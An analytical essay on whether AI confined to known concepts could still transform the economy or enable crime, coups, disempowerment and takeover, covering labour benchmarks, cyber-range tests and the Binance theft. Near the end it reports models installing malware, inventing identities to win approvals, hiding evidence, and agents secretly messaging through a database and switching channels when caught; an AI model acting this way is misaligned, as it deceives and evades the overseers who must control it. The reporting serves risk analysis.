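People deal with the peculiarities of a workplace by learning them. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this the centre of an argument against rapid transformation, disputing the claim that the AI of the time would transform the economy more than the internet had, even if AI progress stopped (Patel, 2025). Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. These tasks were short and involved only text, but the models did them about half as well as Patel wanted.

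Two Anthropic researchers argued that companies could automate white-collar work within five years, even without further progress in AI, by collecting data on each task. Patel thought that less than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear if progress stopped. He saw the main problem as the models' inability to improve on the job. A human editor learns what an audience responds to and gets better over months, whereas a model starts every session with the same abilities. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes.

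Patel's objection is more about what training data covers than about novelty. An editor's knowledge of one podcast's audience involves no new concepts, but no training set includes it. Retraining a model for every employer and every small skill would cost far more than having a person learn on the job. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the essay that retraining could come to resemble human learning if models became better at judging their own work and learned more from each example. Greenblatt also thought that simple retraining would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that something else was limiting the models at most useful tasks.

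The usual substitute is a set of notes that software inserts into the model's working text at the right moment. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay from August 2026, reports that these memory systems are often clumsy and that agents still struggle to learn users' preferences or draw lessons from rare events.

Patel has since become much more optimistic about the pace of AI, but not because models have learned to learn on the job. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Results in AI research, like those in mathematics, are easy to check, so Patel reasons that models could automate AI research first and then produce successors without today's weaknesses. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a discussion from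 late November, repeats the older complaint: GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". Because the new forecast depends on research removing this limit, it gives little support to the idea that present systems could transform the economy by doing routine work.

### Paid work and robots in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures how well AI does jobs that clients have paid for. It consists of 240 projects from the freelancing site Upwork, which took people an average of 29 hours each and were worth over $140,000 in total. Professionals judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) reports that the best model completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably in October 2025, 15.8% in July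 2026 and 41.3% in November.

A sixteenfold rise in about a year, without human-like learning on the job, is strong evidence that better general training can cover a lot of paid work. But these projects suit AI unusually well because each comes with a complete brief and all the files. None involves talking to the client, working for months or doing physical work, so they leave out most of what an employee learns at work. Models do best at sound effects, logos, reports and organising data. They do worst when many files have to agree with one another, as in a 3D model of a house, where one inconsistency can ruin the design.

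Demand for human freelancers has not simply collapsed. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours of work. AI may be making the remaining human tasks more valuable, though clients may also just be using AI for bigger projects. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives radiologists as an example of remaining tasks becoming more valuable. There are more radiologists now than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, and their pay is higher, because they do more than read scans.

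Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup found that 16% of employees used it at work every day in the third quarter of 2026. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Either many firms have not yet reorganised their work around AI, or the tasks it does well rarely limit their profits.

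The national figures don't show explosive growth either. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in that quarter, but Axios attributes part of the upward revision to investment in AI, and building data centres raises output even if the AI they run never automates any work.

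Labour's share of income has fallen, as the *AK* model predicts. International Business Times reports that pay and benefits came to 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI may have contributed, but the decline started before language models did much paid work. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023.

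Robots are further from replacing people. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At that rate, a robot that handled 1,000 parts a day would fail on 40. One worker could probably deal with the failures of several robots, which might make the robots profitable. In a simulation by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the best general-purpose language model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts to control a humanoid robot across ten tasks.

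In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation, however, is 2040. Folding laundry is a single task in a tidy room, whereas robots running a mine or a chip plant would also have to repair each other when they broke down in new ways.

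## Power and danger from known methods

A shortage of capable robots may delay economic transformation for decades, but it does little to delay a theft carried out over a network. Dangers differ in how much human work machines must take over first, and in whether they require an idea nobody has had. If AI can only interpolate, that limit protects people only from the dangers that require such an idea.

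| Danger | What AI would have to do | Would it need more than known concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| Crime and state attacks using known techniques | Carry out documented steps cheaply and persistently | No |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Replace enough soldiers, police and officials | Mostly not, though the first days of a coup are unfamiliar |
| People's gradual loss of influence | Replace people in most work and many decisions | Only if the last human jobs do |
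| AI systems acting against their operators | Deceive people and evade controls | Not for single incidents; disputed for a lasting takeover |
| Weapons based on unknown science | Discover a new physical or biological effect | Yes |

### Known techniques in more hands

A shortage of skilled labour has often limited what criminals and secret police could do with existing knowledge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, yet its attempts to use biological weapons failed. In 1989 East Germany's Stasi employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of 16 million, but they could follow only a fraction of what people said. Software that transcribes and summarises speech could process nearly all of it without having to produce any new concepts.

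Models now supply some of the missing skill. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, finds that models outperform PhD-level experts at planning chemistry and biology lab work and at working out why an experiment failed. Between 2023 and 2025, they also progressed from apprentice-level computer security tasks to ones that typically require ten years' experience. Someone attempting a biological attack would still have to do the physical work, and could fail or attract attention while doing it.

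Cheap labour also changes which targets are profitable to attack. Suppose a criminal team spends $20,000 on each attempted break-in and succeeds one time in twenty. It loses money on any target worth less than $400,000. If software could make equally good attempts for $200 each, the team would break even on targets worth $4,000. Small firms that were never profitable for skilled criminals to attack would then need the defences of large ones.

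### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent troops into Moscow. An elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this restraint by doing the work of people who might refuse. A head of state could deploy military systems built to obey one person. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a hidden loyalty that would remain when armies and ministries adopted them. A few people could also keep exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

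A limit on novelty might prevent a group from out-inventing all its rivals. It would do much less to stop a ruler from replacing soldiers and officials who might disobey, because they mostly do work that people have done many times before. The machines would not have to do all of that work. If a ruler needs 100,000 people to hold a country by force and only 20,000 would obey any order, machines that did 80% of the work would close the gap. In an ordinary economy, the people who did the other 20% could hold back output and demand higher pay, but this ruler could leave that work to the 20,000 people already trusted to obey.

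Still, a coup is a poor setting for a system that depends on precedent. The plotters can't rehearse against the real army, their opponents will improvise, and robots are not yet good enough at physical work to occupy a capital. Keeping power afterwards is more routine, since much of it is watching people, screening officials and enforcing orders. According to a comment in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, the plotters would also be in danger from the AI. To seize power, they would have to trust it, and they could hardly use people to keep it in check, so a coup by a small group would also make it easier for a disloyal AI to take over.

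### When a state no longer needs its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower loss of control that requires no plotters and no sudden jump in AI's abilities. In this account, governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need human work to function. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to educate its workers, and one that recruits its army from the population has a reason not to mistreat people too badly. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If profits from AI replaced wages as the main source of tax, other states might become less responsive too.

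Competition would push firms and governments to hand control to AI systems, since those that kept people in charge would lose ground. The state could pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions faithfully.

This danger requires much more automation than a coup does, so the hard-to-automate tasks that delay economic growth also protect human influence. As long as hospitals need nurses and building sites need electricians, those workers have bargaining power because a strike would be disruptive. If critics are right that some jobs will always require a kind of novelty that machines lack, some of this power would last. But only the people in those jobs would have it, and workers who had been replaced would depend on them to use it on everyone's behalf.

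Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In the two that Jedlička examines, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička points out that people respond to what they think a technology means, often before its main effects arrive, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing it is about to fail. Political movements for and against AI could therefore slow its adoption, reverse it or send countries in different directions. Jedlička finds this only partly comforting, because the conflict over AI might itself be the worst disruption.

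Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Much of this disagreement is about timing. Workers who strike while the economy still needs them can win laws that protect them later, but a strike after full automation would cost their employers almost nothing. If AI improves slowly or stalls for a time, people have longer to act while they still have leverage.

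### Weapons from unknown science

In 1937 nobody could have built an atomic bomb by rearranging known explosives, because nobody knew that neutrons can split uranium atoms. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence in December 1938, and the first bomb exploded less than seven years later. A system that only recombined the concepts of 1937 could not have made that discovery, but it might have helped a great deal afterwards, when most of the money went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium.

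A limit on novelty would therefore stop AI from discovering the next such effect by itself, but AI could still pose a danger by helping a government exploit one that physicists discover. It is also not safe to assume that the limit exists, because AI's mathematical results in 2026 leave less reason to be confident that AI can't find new physical effects. The results do not show that it can, since finding such effects takes experiments as well as reasoning.

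### Breaking one link

Charles Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its harms sooner. Growth speeds up only after machines have taken over nearly all the weak links, while an attacker can do great damage by breaking one. An AI that was superhuman at writing software but ordinary at everything else would add little to growth, yet a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

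The weak-link formula shows how lopsided this can be. Take a task that earns 2% of income, as software does, and let *x* be the amount of it available compared with normal. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5 and no one can quickly change jobs, total output compared with normal is

1/(0.98 + 0.02/*x*).

| Amount of the task available | Change in output if σ = 0.5 | if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
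| Unlimited | +2% | +1% |
| Half of normal | −2% | −3% |
| A tenth of normal | −15% | −51% |

The economy would lose many times more from losing nine-tenths of a small task than it would gain from an unlimited supply of it. However, *x* covers the whole economy, so to reduce it to a tenth, an attacker would have to stop most of the organisations that do the task, not just one bank, and keep them stopped while they restored their backups.

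Attacks have weak links too. If a plan requires someone to obtain a material, make something from it and deliver it without being caught, failure at any stage stops the plan, so AI that helps only with the design may make little difference. Jones's asymmetry is therefore strongest for attacks that take place entirely on computers, where one system might carry out every step.

If the harms may arrive before the benefits, spending on safety should come early as well. Using the common valuation of $10 million for preventing one death, Jones calculates that removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States. Spread over twenty years, that sum would justify spending about 5% of national output each year. Jones acknowledges that the calculation leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk.

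### A test network and a real theft

Cyberattacks are the best case for testing these claims because evaluators can let models attack simulated networks. The AI Security Institute first used a weakly defended network, in which a full attack took 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

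Succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts means getting each step right about 96% of the time, if all the steps are equally hard and any mistake ends the attempt. A company would be unlikely to run its payroll on a system that finished the job only three times in ten. But an attacker who could try five times without being noticed would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting in at least once. Unreliability therefore hinders crime much less than it hinders ordinary business, unless failed attempts alert the defenders, and that test had no defenders to alert.

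The institute's next network, Zero Energy, had stronger protections and, unlike its predecessors, no planted attack route. It took five months to build, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would defeat it. In December the institute announced that two had. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra at $168.

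Given only a goal, the models formed hypotheses about how the network behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that the institute described this work as original research of a kind it had not seen before. The result therefore doesn't cleanly test what known methods can do. Much of the work may still count as interpolation in the wide sense, because the models drew on established knowledge of operating systems and cryptography, and the network let them check whether each attempt had worked.

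The test favoured the attackers. The models ran without their usual safeguards, no security team was watching, and a standard protection for login details was switched off. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, although Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that they still had no login credentials. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the institute thought the models could have done better with a larger budget or a human guide.

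Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation on real software and hardware, found clearer limits. The model solved 63% of the challenges graded Easy, 30% of those graded Medium, 39% of Hard and none of Elite. Its predecessor had solved 14% to 17% of the challenges in each of the first three grades.

OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of cyber risk in terms of new attacks. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies when given only a broad goal. Unknown flaws are often new examples of familiar kinds of mistake, so finding them may not require a new concept. But a model that only repeated documented attacks, even on an enormous scale, might never meet the definition, however much damage it did.

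The October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance relied more clearly on known methods, although people appear to have done most of the work. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's own account. The attackers posed as executives who were hiring and persuaded an employee to download a coding exercise containing malicious software. From that employee's computer, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two engineers' machines. Nine days later, they stole about $6.3 billion.

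The FBI blamed North Korea, whose leader's sister called the accusation a provocation. TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* explains that the country's hackers were already known for using fake job offers, and that security researchers had names for the campaigns. Binance says it detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks during 2026, many of them using similar tricks, but its defences failed to stop this theft, the largest ever of cryptocurrency.

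According to *The Jerusalem Post*, the security executive Ori Segal thought that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element of the attack and that no other step needed AI. The theft is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do for attackers, but much better evidence that an unoriginal attack can be lucrative. According to Qazinform's *New clues emerge in $6.3 billion Binance hack investigation*, the analysis firm TRM Labs attributes about $7.4 billion of thefts in 2026 to hackers linked to North Korea, more than in the previous nine years combined. Thefts on this scale give a poor country under sanctions considerable power.

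The aftermath counts against the most alarming reading of Jones's asymmetry. Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, replaced 98% of the affected assets, and began reopening withdrawals within a week. Breaking this link cost one company billions of dollars but did not bring down the financial system.

### Known attacks and known defences

Defenders have had the chance to study how to block every technique available to an AI that only interpolates, because those techniques are already documented. Software trained on past attacks should also recognise new ones that resemble them. After its April test, the AI Security Institute recommended ordinary precautions, such as installing updates, restricting access and keeping good activity records. It also encouraged organisations to use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Wholly new kinds of attack are rarer and take more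 expertise, so an AI that could not invent them would mostly increase the number of familiar attacks, and defenders could automate their response.

This argument is strong where a defence exists and people use it, but people can know about a danger without being able to stop it. A hospital may know that an old scanner has a security flaw and still be unable to replace it for years. Some well-known diseases have no vaccine or effective treatment. Governments have understood nuclear missiles for more than sixty years, but none has a reliable defence against a large attack. AI that made known attacks cheaper would make this problem worse wherever defence stayed expensive.

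Opponents can also create unfamiliar conditions deliberately. In the best-known demonstration, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit a fixed copy of KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Amateurs could beat their program at normal Go, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not defend the ring in time. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

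Training on such positions did not fully solve the problem. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a 2024 paper with some of the same authors, tested three defences. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat every defended program, mostly with variations on the surrounded ring. These Go programs were specialised, and current language models may fail in different ways.

Even so, the experiments suggest that people could defend themselves against a much more capable machine by behaving in ways that its training did not cover. A network might contain decoys unlike anything in an attacking model's training data, and dissidents might find habits that a surveillance system misclassifies. But the researchers found the weakness by playing many practice games against an exact copy of KataGo, and dissidents would be unlikely to have a copy of the police's software. AI systems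 that guard networks would also have blind spots, which criminals could look for in the same way.

### Whether current systems are the dangerous kind

Thane Ruthenis, who later underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, offered a different reason for reassurance in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). Ruthenis argued that fears of an AI takeover come from what we know about people, who can plot in secret, work towards a goal for years and fight bitterly over small differences in values. Ruthenis thought that language models lacked this capacity to plan in secret, and that developers using the training methods of the time could make them a thousand times larger without creating one that decided to take over the world. Ruthenis still expected harm from misuse, including very cheap mass surveillance.

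Ruthenis argued that the same lack that made these models safe would also prevent them from revolutionising technology or inventing whole new fields. Companies would try to remove that limit because they wanted more capable AI, and doing so would remove the safety too. Ruthenis worried that a seemingly small design change would make language models dangerous while researchers went on believing they were harmless.

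AI's recent discoveries challenge this argument. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not a new field, but it is a far greater achievement than one would expect from Ruthenis's account of language models. Perhaps the protection has begun to weaken, especially since developers now train models through long, graded practice as agents. Or perhaps great discoveries don't require the kind of mind that Ruthenis feared, in which case the limit on what models can do was never the same as the limit on how dangerous they can be. A review posted beneath the essay questioned the protection from the start, arguing that a model trained to predict the decisions of people with goals might come to pursue goals itself.

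There is some evidence of models misbehaving without instructions. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. The researchers halted the test after about an hour. OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had secretly exchanged messages through a database and found another channel after researchers closed the first. One of the agents later tried to hack another company. These few incidents don't establish how common such behaviour is, but human criminals already use all of these tactics, so an inability to invent new methods would not have ruled any of them out.

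Incidents like these are far from a seizure of power, and an AI without new ideas might well fail to defeat people who were actively resisting it. But a limit on what an AI can do is no reason to think it will do what its operators intend, and the limit may even hide the problem. According to the review of Ruthenis's essay, current models do not yet face the conditions that cause most concern: a goal too complex to specify fully, decisions that nobody can rehearse in a simulation, and enough ability to make a catastrophic mistake. Their good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how a successor with that ability would behave.

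### How long a limit would last

Suppose that language models really are confined to known concepts and that a different kind of AI would not be. Some critics conclude that truly dangerous AI must be far off. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander disputed this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law. According to this rule, something that has already lasted *t* years has an even chance of lasting another *t*. The chance that it ends within the next *s* years is

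*s*/(*t* + *s*).

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. Nine years have passed without an advance of similar importance, so the chance of one within the next three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to around 2010. The same formula gives a 25% chance of another advance that large within a little over five years. So even if AGI requires new ideas, its arrival around 2030 is a serious possibility.

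The rule is a crude way to express ignorance, since its only input is elapsed time. It also gives a 10% chance that the next advance as important as the transformer will take more than 81 years. And AGI might need several such advances, or one larger than either of Alexander's examples.

Alexander has other reasons to expect a short wait. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and Alexander expects even faster growth once AI systems can contribute to the research. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but much of that time was spent building larger systems, and companies already have the computers to train a new design at scale. Alexander also suggests that companies have had little reason to try alternatives while language models keep improving. If progress stalled, they would start testing ideas that researchers have already proposed.

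A system that only interpolates might help find its own successor. The transformer was largely a recombination of known methods. Its central technique, attention, which lets a network weigh the relevance of each word to the others, had been in use since 2014, and its designers combined it with other components that were already known. If the next design is a similar recombination, today's models might find it even if they can only interpolate, as critics claim.
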